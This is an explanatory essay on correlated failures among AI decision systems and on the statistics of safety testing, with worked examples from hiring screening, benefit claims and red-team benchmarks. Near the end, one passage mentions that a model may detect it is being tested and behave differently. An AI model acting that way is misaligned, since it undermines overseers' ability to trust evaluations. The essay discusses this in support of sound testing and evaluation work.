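Suppose 1 percent of benefit claims are difficult, each program independently fails on 10 percent of those, and no program ever fails on the rest. Each program then fails on one claim in 1,000. Two programs fail together on one claim in 10,000, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent across all claims. A majority vote among three programs fails on 28 claims in 100,000, so it removes almost three quarters of the failures instead of nearly all. If each program failed on 60 percent of the difficult claims, voting would make things slightly worse, because the majority would usually be wrong on those claims.

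Littlewood and Miller extended the argument to programs written by different methods. The variance becomes a covariance, which measures whether the same inputs are hard for both methods. It can be negative if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. In principle, two very different kinds of check could therefore fail together less often than independent ones would.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. In their experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and was then run on a million more. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Later analysis traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds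 of mistake, chiefly in geometry.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used the original specification and combined 23 models with three programming languages, for 69 attempts. Of the programs, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those made no mistakes on the next million inputs. But on 429 inputs at least two programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

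Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake. The specification required the smallest circle that encloses three points, but these programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is much too large when the points form a long, flat triangle. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs written by several companies' agents.

Voting still reduced failures. Across all 17,296 possible groups of three, the average was 131 failures, compared with 387 for a single program. The worst group failed 419 times, and the worst single program failed 10,469 times.

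Much of the improvement, however, came from outvoting that one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. The published counts suggest that 18 of the 48 programs share a fault that makes them fail on the same 419 inputs. Any group of three containing at least two of these programs would fail on all 419, and the 5,406 such groups alone would account for the average of 131. A program picked at random has a 38 percent chance of containing the common fault, and a group of three has a 31 percent chance of failing because of it, so voting removed the unusual faults but did little about the common one.

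### Gaps in shared training data

Models may also fail together because they learned from the same data. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask when models trained on one dataset can still fail separately. They distinguish errors that come from chance in training from errors that come from the data.

If a model misjudges a claimant because of an unlucky random choice during training, training it again may fix the error. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the chance that k separately trained models all misjudge the claimant shrinks exponentially as k grows. The main conditions are that the training method usually produces a model that is right about that claimant, and that the resulting models' predictions depend little on the particular training sample.

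Retraining cannot supply information that the data lacks. Suppose one claimant in 10,000 belongs to a group with an unusual but valid work history, and the agency trains its models on 10,000 old claims. There is about a 37 percent chance that none of those claims comes from the group. In that case, every model may refuse the whole group, however many the agency trains. The agency needs about 46,000 claims to bring the chance of missing the group below 1 percent.

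With a fixed amount of data, training two models on separate halves can be better than using one model twice. Each model is likely to be somewhat less accurate, but the two are less likely to fail together. The proofs cover simple yes-or-no classifiers. Large language models from different companies may have learned from much of the same public text, so the agency cannot assume that models from two suppliers were trained on separate data.

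### A second model or more testing

Suppose the two models in the last section's example come from different companies. Each wrongly refuses 1 percent of a million eligible claimants, and the agency refuses a claim only if both models refuse it. At the correlation of 0.40 that Begin and colleagues measured, about 4,100 of the 10,000 wrongful refusals would remain, and at Li and Hai's hidden-score correlation of 0.6, about 1,900 would. Both correlations come from test questions that models got wrong much more than 1 percent of the time, so the true number could fall outside that range. The agency would also pay more claims that it should have refused.

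It could instead send every disagreement to a caseworker. At a correlation of 0.40, the two models would disagree about 11,900 of these eligible claimants, or 1.2 percent. Caseworkers who decided those claims correctly would prevent about 5,900 of the first model's wrongful refusals. They would also have to review disagreements over ineligible claimants, but they would still prevent more than half of the errors by reviewing a small share of the claims. They would not see the other 4,100 wrongful refusals, because both models would refuse those claims.

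Adding many more models helps less than the correlations between pairs of models suggest. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed the same 17 problems, more than twice as many as we would expect from those correlations. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have got those problems right. Chen also tried four ways of sending each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly, and none did reliably better than always using the best model.

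Voting can be less accurate than using the best model alone if the other models are weaker. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a test in which a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84 percent of the questions, while the best model alone was right on 91 percent. For 98 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the correct answer, but the majority often chose a different one. An agency has to test the models on cases with known answers to find out which is best.

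Testing can also remove a fault that two models share. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, a program with the common geometrical fault had a 92 percent chance of passing the 200 entry tests. About 7,200 random tests would have had a 95 percent chance of exposing the fault. Programmers could then have repaired it in every program that had it, whereas a vote between two programs with the fault would have failed every time the fault appeared. But each test needs a known right answer. For the benefits agency, 7,200 tests would require experienced staff to decide 7,200 old claims with great care.

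The agency pays for testing mostly before release, and a repair then benefits every later decision, whereas a second model costs money on every claim for as long as it runs. The agency should therefore spend first on testing the model it has, and use a second one to make that testing cheaper. If both models run on old claims, staff can start with those on which they disagree, since at least one model must be wrong. Staff should also check a random sample of the claims on which the models agree, because errors the models share can only be found there.

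## When the same people are failed everywhere

A job applicant wrongly rejected by one employer can usually apply to another, and a patient who doubts a diagnosis can see a second doctor. These fallbacks work only if the second decision-maker does not repeat the first one's mistake. The correlations in the last section suggest that decision-makers who rely on similar models often repeat each other's mistakes, so the same few people may get a wrong answer wherever they go.

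Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this *outcome homogenisation*. It means that the same people receive bad outcomes from every decision-maker they deal with, more often than chance predicts. If every decider fails a person, that person has suffered a *systemic failure*. The measure compares how often this happens with how often it would happen if the deciders failed independently:

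Homogenisation = share of people whom every decider fails ÷ (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Here f₁ is the first decider's failure rate, f₂ the second's, and so on for all k deciders. A value of 1 means systemic failures are as common as independence predicts, and 0 means there are none.

### Three employers and 1,000 applicants

Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to the same three employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 200 of them. That makes 600 wrongful rejections, however they are spread among the applicants.

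| How the rejections fall | Rejected at least once | Rejected by all three | Homogenisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each employer rejects a different 200 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| The employers err independently | about 488 | about 8 | 1 |
| All three reject the same 200 | 200 | 200 | 25 |

The example is a larger version of one in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023), which points out that the gap between no offers and one offer is usually much wider than between one and two. Every employer in the table judges 80 percent of these applicants correctly, so average accuracy doesn't distinguish the three cases.

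The ratio is easy to misread because its highest possible value depends on how often the deciders fail. If all three employers reject the same one applicant in five, the ratio is 25. If they reject the same one in 100, the ratio is 10,000. The same effect appears in real systems. On one set of spoken commands, three commercial speech recognisers failed 22, 26 and 47 percent of the time, and all three failed together on 13 percent of the recordings, about five times the independent rate. On another set, they failed 1.5, 1.5 and 4.3 percent of the time, and all three failed together on only 0.2 percent of the recordings, but this was roughly 200 times the independent rate. A tester should therefore report the share of people whom everyone fails alongside the ratio.

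A ratio above 1 also does not prove that the deciders share a component. Some cases are harder than others, and that alone makes joint failures more common, as the last section's arithmetic for separately written programs showed. Toups and colleagues still used independence as their baseline, arguing that what is hard for one kind of decider may be easy for another. For example, they easily labelled a sample of the faces whose expressions all three commercial systems had misread.

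To test whether sharing training data makes models fail the same people, Bommasani and colleagues trained models to predict different facts about the same people, such as whether someone in the US census data had a job or health insurance. In some sets, all the models learned from the same people's records, while in others each model learned from a separate random sample of the same size. Error rates were nearly identical, but the models with shared data usually failed the same individuals more often. The researchers found little of this homogenisation when they compared racial groups in the census data instead of individuals, so an audit by race alone could miss it. Building on the same large pre-trained model had mixed effects, and for photographs it produced less homogenisation than training each model from scratch.

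### One vendor and 156 employers

The best evidence from real decisions comes from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for other firms. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in the role from random people in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5, on average 58.2 percent of the applicants for a position. The researchers treated everyone else as rejected because they thought an employer with about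 2,400 applications per position was unlikely to look at them. They could not see what employers actually did.

Forty-two of the models served more than one employer, so an applicant could get the same score from two companies, though few did. More often, different models scored the same game results, because pymetrics stored each person's results and reused them for 330 days.

Of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 41.8 percent of its applicants, the average rate, about 3 percent would have got none. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent got no recommendation, compared with about one in 6,000 by the same rough calculation. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so that 4 percent is about 21 people, and the result for four applications is much more reliable. The researchers calculated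 their baseline from each position's actual rejection rate, and at every number of applications, more people were rejected everywhere than that baseline predicted.

People who find a job stop applying, so those who reach ten applications may be harder to place than most. In a simulation that avoids this problem, the researchers had pymetrics score 1,000 randomly chosen past applicants with 495 of its models. Scoring worked for 939 of them, and each was recommended by at least 52 models.

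But nobody applies for 495 kinds of job, so the researchers gave each applicant a more realistic set of models, which included those they had really faced and any others that shared an applicant with those. The sets averaged 145 models. When the researchers drew models from these sets at random, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the models had been independent. Since 0.1 percent of 939 people is about one person, the exact number depends on a few hard cases.

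None of this shows that pymetrics was wrong about anyone, because the study has no separate measure of who would have done the jobs well. Someone unsuited to all ten positions should be rejected for all of them.

The researchers tried to deal with this by comparing their results with an earlier study, in which Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Bommasani and colleagues treated résumés with the same name and personal characteristics as one applicant. The share of these applicants who heard back from nobody was close to what would be expected if the companies made their decisions independently. Of the 124 who made ten applications, 3.2 percent heard back from nobody, compared with a predicted 6.4 percent, a difference of about four people. The 3.2 percent is close to the vendor's 4 percent, but these companies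 ignored about three quarters of all applications, so chance alone would leave many applicants without a reply.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess at pymetrics may therefore be specific to centralised screening. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline and his co-authors deliberately made their résumés equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and employers who judged them independently would still tend to agree about the weakest. A fairer comparison would put the same real applicants through several unrelated screening systems.

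### Disparities that cancel out in the total

The hiring data also contained a problem that is visible without following individual applicants. Under the "four-fifths rule" used by US regulators, a hiring process deserves scrutiny if one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the most-selected group's and the difference is too large to be chance. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3 percent of White applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The second figure is 90 percent of the first, so pymetrics passes. Its researchers had earlier published the same conclusion from pooled data.

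But US guidelines apply the rule to each job, and the result changes when each position is tested separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 failed the test, and those positions received about 26 percent of applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 47 of 883 positions failed, and those received about 15 percent of applications from Asian applicants. If both groups had been recommended for these positions at the rate of the most-selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

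Pooling hides such gaps because a position that favours a group offsets one that disfavours it. A vendor that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could still show equal totals. But when hundreds of positions are tested separately, some will fail by chance. The researchers corrected for this, which reduced the number of positions that failed for Black applicants from 136 to 82. About 60 percent of applicants did not give their race, so the true number could be higher. A failed test is grounds for an investigation but does not by itself make the hiring illegal.

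A 2021 New York City law requires bias audits of hiring algorithms. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the worked example in the city's guidance appears to merge data from several employers, the same calculation that made pymetrics look fair.

### How a better ranking can produce worse hires

A shared algorithm can harm employers as well as applicants. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's two-firm model, the firms hire in random order, and each picks the available applicant it ranks highest. If they share a ranking, the second firm gets that ranking's second choice without any new information, whereas its own evaluator would give it a fresh opinion on everyone who is left.

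Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 points to either firm. Each firm's own evaluator puts the best candidate first 47.4 percent of the time, and the shared algorithm does so 49.1 percent of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan's results cover a standard way of generating imperfect rankings, the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Under that model, a firm can expect these points from its hire:

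| This firm uses | If the other uses the algorithm | If the other uses its own evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm | 1.146 | 1.176 |
| Its own evaluator | 1.144 | 1.152 |

The algorithm is the better choice for each firm, whatever the other does. Both firms therefore adopt it and expect 1.146 points each, although they would have expected 1.152 if both had kept their own evaluators.

The loss is only about 0.4 percent, and in this example the trap exists only when the algorithm ranks the best candidate first between about 48.9 and 49.7 percent of the time. Above that range, both firms gain by sharing it. Kleinberg and Raghavan give another example with a loss of about 4 percent, and one with three firms in which each firm's result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. They also found kinds of ranking error for which sharing makes no difference, and a case with 15 candidates in which a firm does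 better by copying its competitor's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own. Their theorem shows that a more accurate shared algorithm can make hiring worse, but it gives no reason to expect a large effect.

The effect can be larger with many firms. Peng and Garg, in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, model each firm's score for an applicant as the applicant's true value plus random noise. When firms score separately, an applicant gets a job if at least one score is above the market's cutoff. With enough firms, strong applicants almost always get at least one high score, so the firms together hire nearly the best people available even though each one judges badly. When all firms use the same score, a strong applicant who gets an unlucky score is rejected everywhere, and adding firms does not help.

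This result holds only when extreme errors are rare. In follow-up work, the same researchers found that if extreme errors are common enough, separate scoring ends up choosing people at random. They also tested the idea on US census records, treating people with high incomes as the strong applicants and using simple models to predict who they were. Five firms with different models chose better than five firms sharing any one of those models in 47 of 50 comparisons in Texas, but in only 19 of 50 in California.

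### When the number of jobs is fixed

Raghavan and Brian Hedden later argued in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that the fears about exclusion are mostly mistaken. They start with the number of jobs. Suppose three employers have 200 vacancies each and 1,000 people apply to all of them. If the employers fill their vacancies, 600 people get jobs and 400 do not, whether or not the employers share an algorithm. With a shared ranking, the first employer hires the top 200 and the second hires the next 200, so the person ranked 201st still gets a job after being rejected by the first employer.

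The earlier example gave a different answer because it fixed how many people each employer rejected. If employers hire everyone above a set score, using separate algorithms leaves fewer people without a job, but only because it increases the total number of jobs. When the number of vacancies is fixed, the cutoff score adjusts instead. Peng and Garg prove that the cutoff is lower when firms share an algorithm, by just enough to fill the same number of places.

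Critics also worry that a shared algorithm could shut out a whole race or sex, since one biased algorithm is more likely than 90 with the same bias. Hedden and Raghavan answer that separate algorithms can exclude people without ranking them last. If 90 firms each hire one person and each has a different favourite, someone who ranks second at all 90 gets no job. Sharing an algorithm is riskier when every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, because a group is then certain to be excluded. When no available algorithm does that, sharing one excludes no group, whereas separate algorithms still might.

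They add that a single algorithm may be easier to audit, because outcomes follow directly from its ranking. With many algorithms, outcomes also depend on who hires first and how the rankings interact. The pymetrics study partly supports this. Researchers could score 939 people with 495 models only because the models give the same answer to the same input every time, and no one could have asked 495 recruiters to do the same. But the vendor had to agree to provide the data, and its own audit had missed the disparities because it pooled the results.

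Hedden and Raghavan take the objection that a shared system may stop learning more seriously. An algorithm that never puts someone forward gets no evidence that it misjudged them. In their model, people repeatedly choose between two options and always pick the one with the better record so far. If the better option starts with bad luck, everyone may abandon it for good. Over a long enough period, this is more likely when everyone sees the same record than when separate groups keep separate ones. A shared algorithm can avoid the problem by deliberately trying uncertain options. It can also combine the scores of many separate algorithms, which in their simulations led to better hires than using either the separate algorithms or a single ordinary one. But somebody would still have to collect all the separate assessments, which may take more resources than sharing was supposed to save.

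The argument about numbers is sound, but it doesn't show which applicants are left out, and it covers final jobs rather than the screening stage. Peng and Garg find that in a market with many firms, a shared algorithm makes some strong applicants more likely to get no job, while everyone who is hired gets their first choice. At the screening stage, pymetrics recommended everyone above a fixed score, so the number of applicants who reached a human recruiter could vary, even if the number hired could not. Hedden and Raghavan think that reaching a recruiter is worth little to someone who is not hired.

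They also consider whether a shared algorithm could leave the same people jobless year after year, which would concentrate the harm even with a constant number of jobs. They think this is unlikely, since any decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work. But that depends on how the algorithm is built. The pymetrics models scored only the games and used the stored results for 330 days, so an applicant who earned a new qualification in that time would have received the same score from the same model.

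### Benefits and diagnoses are not rationed

Everyone who meets the conditions for an unemployment benefit is entitled to it. When the agency wrongly refuses an eligible claimant, it does not pay someone else instead. The agency is like the employer who hires everyone above a set score, and in that case sharing a model does increase the number of people left with nothing.

Suppose 100,000 people are each entitled to unemployment benefit, food aid and health cover, and each programme wrongly refuses 2 percent of them. If the errors were independent, about one person would lose all three. If the programmes shared one model that failed the same people each time, 2,000 would lose all three. There would be 6,000 wrongful refusals either way, but someone who still receives food aid and health cover can probably manage while appealing against the refusal of unemployment benefit. A programme with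 a capped budget and a waiting list is closer to hiring, because a place refused to one family goes to another.

Within a single programme, a rejected claimant can ask for an internal review or make a new claim. If the reviewer relies on the same model, or gives its answer too much weight, the claimant has in effect had only one decision. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) judges a gatekeeper's severity by how many people and opportunities it affects and how strictly it controls access. By that standard, a benefits model that makes final decisions is more severe than pymetrics was. Applicants rejected by pymetrics could still apply to firms that did not use it, but no other agency pays the benefit.

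Correct diagnoses are not rationed either, since giving one to a patient doesn't stop the next patient from getting one. Toups and colleagues compared well-known skin-disease models with certified dermatologists on the same images. Within each group, members were all right or all wrong together more often than they would be if their errors were independent, and this effect was stronger among the dermatologists. A second human opinion may therefore be a weaker safeguard than patients assume. But the dermatologists agreed about equally often on every skin tone, while the models were more likely to succeed or fail together on darker skin. Patients with darker skin would therefore gain less from a second model's opinion than other patients would.

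Hedden and Raghavan limit their claim in a similar way. They extend it to lending and college admissions, where the amount of money and the number of places are roughly fixed, and leave medicine and criminal justice to later work. Lending is a doubtful case, because a bank that finds more borrowers who are likely to repay may be able to raise more money to lend.

### Testing by person and by place

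Average accuracy on old claims will not reveal any of this. The agency also needs what Toups and colleagues call a failure matrix, a table with a row for each person and a column for each decision that person could face. The columns could be the decisions of the three programmes or, within one programme, the first decision, the internal review and the next claim. The agency can then count the people who have no recourse because every decision about them is wrong, and compare that number with what independent errors would produce.

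An agency should recheck the same cases after every update. Toups and colleagues tracked commercial systems that analyze text, faces and speech over three years. When one of three competing systems improved, on average only 10 percent of its newly correct answers were on cases that both others got wrong, although such cases made up 27 percent of its earlier mistakes. In one year, Amazon's system for judging whether a text is positive or negative corrected 303 of its mistakes on one dataset, and for each of them at least one competitor had already been right. The agency could likewise report better accuracy each year while the same claimants kept losing.

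The agency also needs separate results for each setting, such as each office, programme or type of claim. A model that is too strict with seasonal workers in one office and too lenient in another can look accurate overall. With hundreds of such results, some will look bad by chance, so staff should allow for that, as in the hiring research, and then check the worst results against fresh cases.

Neither table will show a fault that affects people missing from the test. Cohen and colleagues worry about rare groups that shared training data can leave out, and a random sample of old claims will probably include few or no people from these groups either. Caseworkers who know which work histories are valid but unusual can write claims with those histories and add them to the test.

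## What a run of tests without failure proves

Suppose the benefits agency wants its model to almost never accuse an honest claimant of fraud. It picks 10,000 old claims at random, runs the model on them and finds no false accusations. The model will then decide 10 million claims over ten years.

A run of 10,000 tests without a false accusation is strong evidence against a common fault. A model that made one false accusation per 1,000 claims would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of such a run. But the run is much weaker evidence against rarer faults, which can still harm thousands of people over 10,000,000 decisions.

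### The rule of three

If the failure probability is p, the model passes a single test with probability 1−p. If the tests are independent, it passes all t of them with probability (1−p)^t. To find the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1−p)^t = 0.05

t × ln(1−p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/t

The last step works because ln(1−p) is very close to −p when p is small. Any higher p would make the clean run even less likely, so statisticians say with 95 percent confidence that p is below 3/t, a result called the rule of three. For 99 percent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, which is why Littlewood asks for about 4,600 clean tests to support a failure probability of one in 1,000, and 46,000 to support one in 10,000.

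"95 percent confidence" that p is below the limit means that a system worse than the limit would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing every test (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*). It does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that p is below the limit.

For the agency, 3/t is three in 10,000, so the model could still make 3,000 false accusations in 10,000,000 decisions. To bring the expected number of false accusations below one, the agency would have to show that p is below one in 10,000,000. That would require about 30,000,000 tests without a failure, three times the number of decisions the model will ever make.

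The 3,000 is an upper limit, and the model may be far better than that. It would have to be far better to have a good chance of passing. A model that makes one false accusation per 10,000 claims is well within the limit but has only a 37 percent chance of a clean run. For a 95 percent chance, it would need a failure probability of about one in 195,000, nearly 60 times lower than the limit a clean run establishes. If the tests reveal a single false accusation, the limit rises to about 4.7/t. The agency would then need about 15,800 tests in total, with no second failure, to bring the limit back down to three in 10,000.

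The same arithmetic applies to tests of whether AI models give harmful answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that a perfect score on AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts, is still consistent with a failure probability of 0.57 percent. Kaur also calculates how strongly a clean run favours one model over another that fails twice as often. If the two models fail on 0.5 percent and 1 percent of prompts, 520 clean answers favour the safer one by about 14 to 1. If they fail once in 2,000 and once in 1,000, the same result favours the safer one by only 1.3 to 1. By Kaur's formula, it would take about 46 million clean tests to favour a failure rate of one in 20,000,000 over one in 10,000,000 by 10 to 1.

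### The chance of no failure at all

The agency may also want to know how likely the model is to make all 10,000,000 decisions without a false accusation. This takes a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a *prior*, a statement of how likely each value of p seemed before the tests, and updates it with the test results. The simplest prior, the uniform prior, treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

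Under a uniform prior, the average chance of passing k tests in a row is 1/(k+1). Passing t tests and then making N correct decisions is the same as passing t+N tests in a row, so:

Chance of no failure in the next N decisions = [1/(t+N+1)] ÷ [1/(t+1)] = (t+1)/(t+N+1)

When N equals t, this probability is about one half. After 10,000 clean tests, the chance of 10,000,000 decisions without a false accusation is about 0.1 percent. The agency should expect about 1,000 false accusations, with a 5 percent chance of more than 3,000. Under this prior, the limit from the rule of three can therefore be read as a probability.

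| Clean tests | Limit on expected failures in 10,000,000 decisions (95 percent confidence) | Chance of no failure (uniform prior) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 0.1 percent |
| 1,000,000 | 30 | 9 percent |
| 10,000,000 | 3 | 50 percent |
| 30,000,000 | 1 | 75 percent |
| 190,000,000 | 0.16 | 95 percent |

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses the equivalent result for systems that run continuously. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Flight-control software may have to meet a billion-hour standard. Someone with no other evidence would need to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, more than 100,000 years, before giving it even odds of lasting another billion.

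### What a stronger belief beforehand adds

A uniform prior is far too pessimistic about most software. It assumes a program is as likely to fail more than half the time as it is to fail less often, although no competent developer would submit such an unreliable program for testing. Littlewood and Strigini concede that their own version is unrealistic, so they also work out what someone would have to believe beforehand to reach a strong conclusion from a short test.

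In one example, a system needs an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but the test lasts only 1,000 hours. One prior that gives the system that 50 percent chance after it passes the test already gives it a 45.8 percent chance beforehand, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior.

The prior can also produce confidence that the tests don't justify. Suppose the agency gives its model a 20 percent chance of having no fault that leads to false accusations. If it treats every other value of p as equally likely, 10,000 clean tests raise that 20 percent to 99.96 percent. If it instead thinks a faulty model would make a false accusation once in 100,000 claims, the same tests raise it only to 22 percent. The two priors differ mainly in how much weight they give to very rare faults, which 10,000 tests are unlikely to detect.

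*Conservative Bayesian inference* deals with this by requiring the assessor to state only beliefs that evidence can support. It then takes the worst answer that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give. Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive that worst case for future failure-free operation in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

Suppose that before testing, the agency is 90 percent sure that p is at most one in 100,000,000, and can justify no other belief about it. By Salako and Muhammad's formula, the chance of 10,000,000 decisions without a false accusation is at least 81.4 percent before any tests, 81.5 percent after 10,000 tests without failure and 88 percent after 10,000,000. After 10,000 tests, the prior that gives the lowest chance puts the remaining 10 percent on a p of about seven in 10,000,000. A p that high would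 cause about seven false accusations in ten years but would almost never cause a failure in 10,000 tests.

The agency would struggle to justify being 90 percent sure. It could cite the developer's record, but Littlewood and Strigini show how little a record proves. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n+1)/(n+2). Nine successes would give 91 percent, but to count them as successes, the developer would have to have shown that each of the nine earlier models had a failure probability below one in 100,000,000.

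### Why repairing faults does not close the gap

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached similar conclusions in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system that may fail with a probability of only one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before failing. They calculated how long a test should take to produce just one failure:

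| Copies on test | Expected duration |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such a system and that a single failure gives a very imprecise estimate.

Developers normally repair faults as testing finds them, so the failure probability falls over time. Engineers call this *reliability growth*. If the fall is steady, a statistical formula can extend the trend to predict how reliable the program will be after further repairs. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from six programs. One of them failed on 98 percent of inputs after its first repair and on 0.077 percent after its sixth. At ten inputs a second, the flight requirement allows about three failures per quadrillion inputs. The trend suggested that the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs,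 but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Even these figures depend on a trend seen in a handful of repairs continuing unchanged to failure rates that nobody has observed.

Progress slows because testing tends to find the most frequent faults first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing each one improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70.

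### Fast tests and slow checks

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in real use but can process them quickly in a test. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for their flight requirement falls from 1.14 million years at ten inputs a second to 32 years at one an hour and 16 days at one a month. They doubt this would help much in practice, because slow systems usually need more time for each input and testers have to check whether each answer is right.

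A model that decides benefit claims fits the first part of the exception well. The agency receives about one claim every 32 seconds, and it can run as many copies of the model as it can pay for. If a claim takes ten seconds, 1,000 copies could process 30,000,000 of them in three and a half days. The target is also much easier to reach than the one for aircraft. It allows one failure in 10,000,000 decisions, which is about 36 million times the aircraft rate of three in a quadrillion.

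Finding 30 million realistic claims is harder. At a million claims a year, the agency would need 30 years of records, many of them from before changes in the law. It could generate artificial claims instead, but it would have to show that they resemble real ones.

Someone then has to check the answers, and how much work that takes depends on the kind of failure. To find false accusations, staff need to check only the claims on which the model makes an accusation. If it accuses 2 percent of claimants, 10,000 tests produce 200 accusations to investigate, and 30,000,000 tests produce 600,000. At the caseworkers' old pace of 1,000 claims a year, investigating 600,000 would take one person 600 years.

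Counting payments to people who are not entitled takes much more work, because they are hidden among the claims the model approves. If the model approves most claims, staff would have to decide most of the 30,000,000 again, which could take up to 30,000 years of one person's work. That is three times the work of deciding all 10,000,000 real claims by hand. Checking only the claims where the model and the original caseworker disagree would save most of this work but miss the mistakes they both made.

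Some tasks can be checked automatically. If an AI model writes programs that sort lists, a few lines of ordinary code can check whether each list came out in order, so millions of tests cost little more than the computing time. No such check exists for fraud, which depends on what the claimant intended. The agency can still run millions of tests on fraud decisions, but it can't check the results automatically, so it needs ways to learn about rare failures from fewer tests.

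Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noticed the same shift when they returned to their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Cheaper computers had made very long tests feasible, so the main doubt was now whether people could trust the test equipment and the method of judging answers. They also objected to readers who had credited them with a fixed limit on what testing can prove, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

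### Tests that count for less than they seem

The formulas assume that the tests are a random sample of real use. Before the Sizewell B reactor opened, engineers tested its protection software intensively, but according to Littlewood the tests did not reflect how often each situation would arise in operation. The software was originally supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts decided that the evidence supported only one failure in 1,000, then re-examined the safety of the whole plant and found that this was enough. A representative test large enough to check the original target was run only after licensing.

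Small groups suffer most from an unrepresentative sample. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists apply the rule of three separately to groups such as older patients. If seasonal workers make up 2 percent of claimants, a random sample of 10,000 claims will include about 200 of theirs, and a run without failure puts an upper limit of about 1.5 percent on the model's failure probability for them. If they file 200,000 claims over ten years, that could mean 3,000 false accusations. If the sample came from a year with few seasonal workers and includes only ten of their claims, the limit rises to 26 percent, or about 52,000 false accusations.

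A model may also behave differently in a test because it detects that it is being tested. Kaur points out that more tests of the same kind would then help little, since all the results would depend on that one reaction.

Near-duplicates reduce the number of separate tests. Suppose the agency creates its 10,000 test claims by making 20 versions of each of 500 real claims, changing only the names and dates. If the model treats all 20 versions of a claim alike, it has passed only 500 separate tests, and the limit rises from 3,000 false accusations to 60,000.

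Repeating the same question has a similar effect. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports results from 9,000 answers per model, but to only 90 prompts. If all 9,000 of a model's answers had been harmless, the upper limit on its failure probability for new prompts would have been anywhere from 0.03 to about 3 percent, depending on how closely answers to the same prompt agreed.

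Repeating a prompt can reveal failures that a single attempt misses. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), researchers collected 100 answers for each combination of prompt and settings. About 5.5 percent of answers were failures even at the least random setting. The paper concludes that asking once underestimates the risk. That is true of any single prompt, which may pass once and fail later. But asking each prompt once does not bias an estimate of the average failure probability, as long as the prompts are a random sample of real use. An agency that can run 10,000 tests learns the most about that average by testing 10,000 different claims once each.

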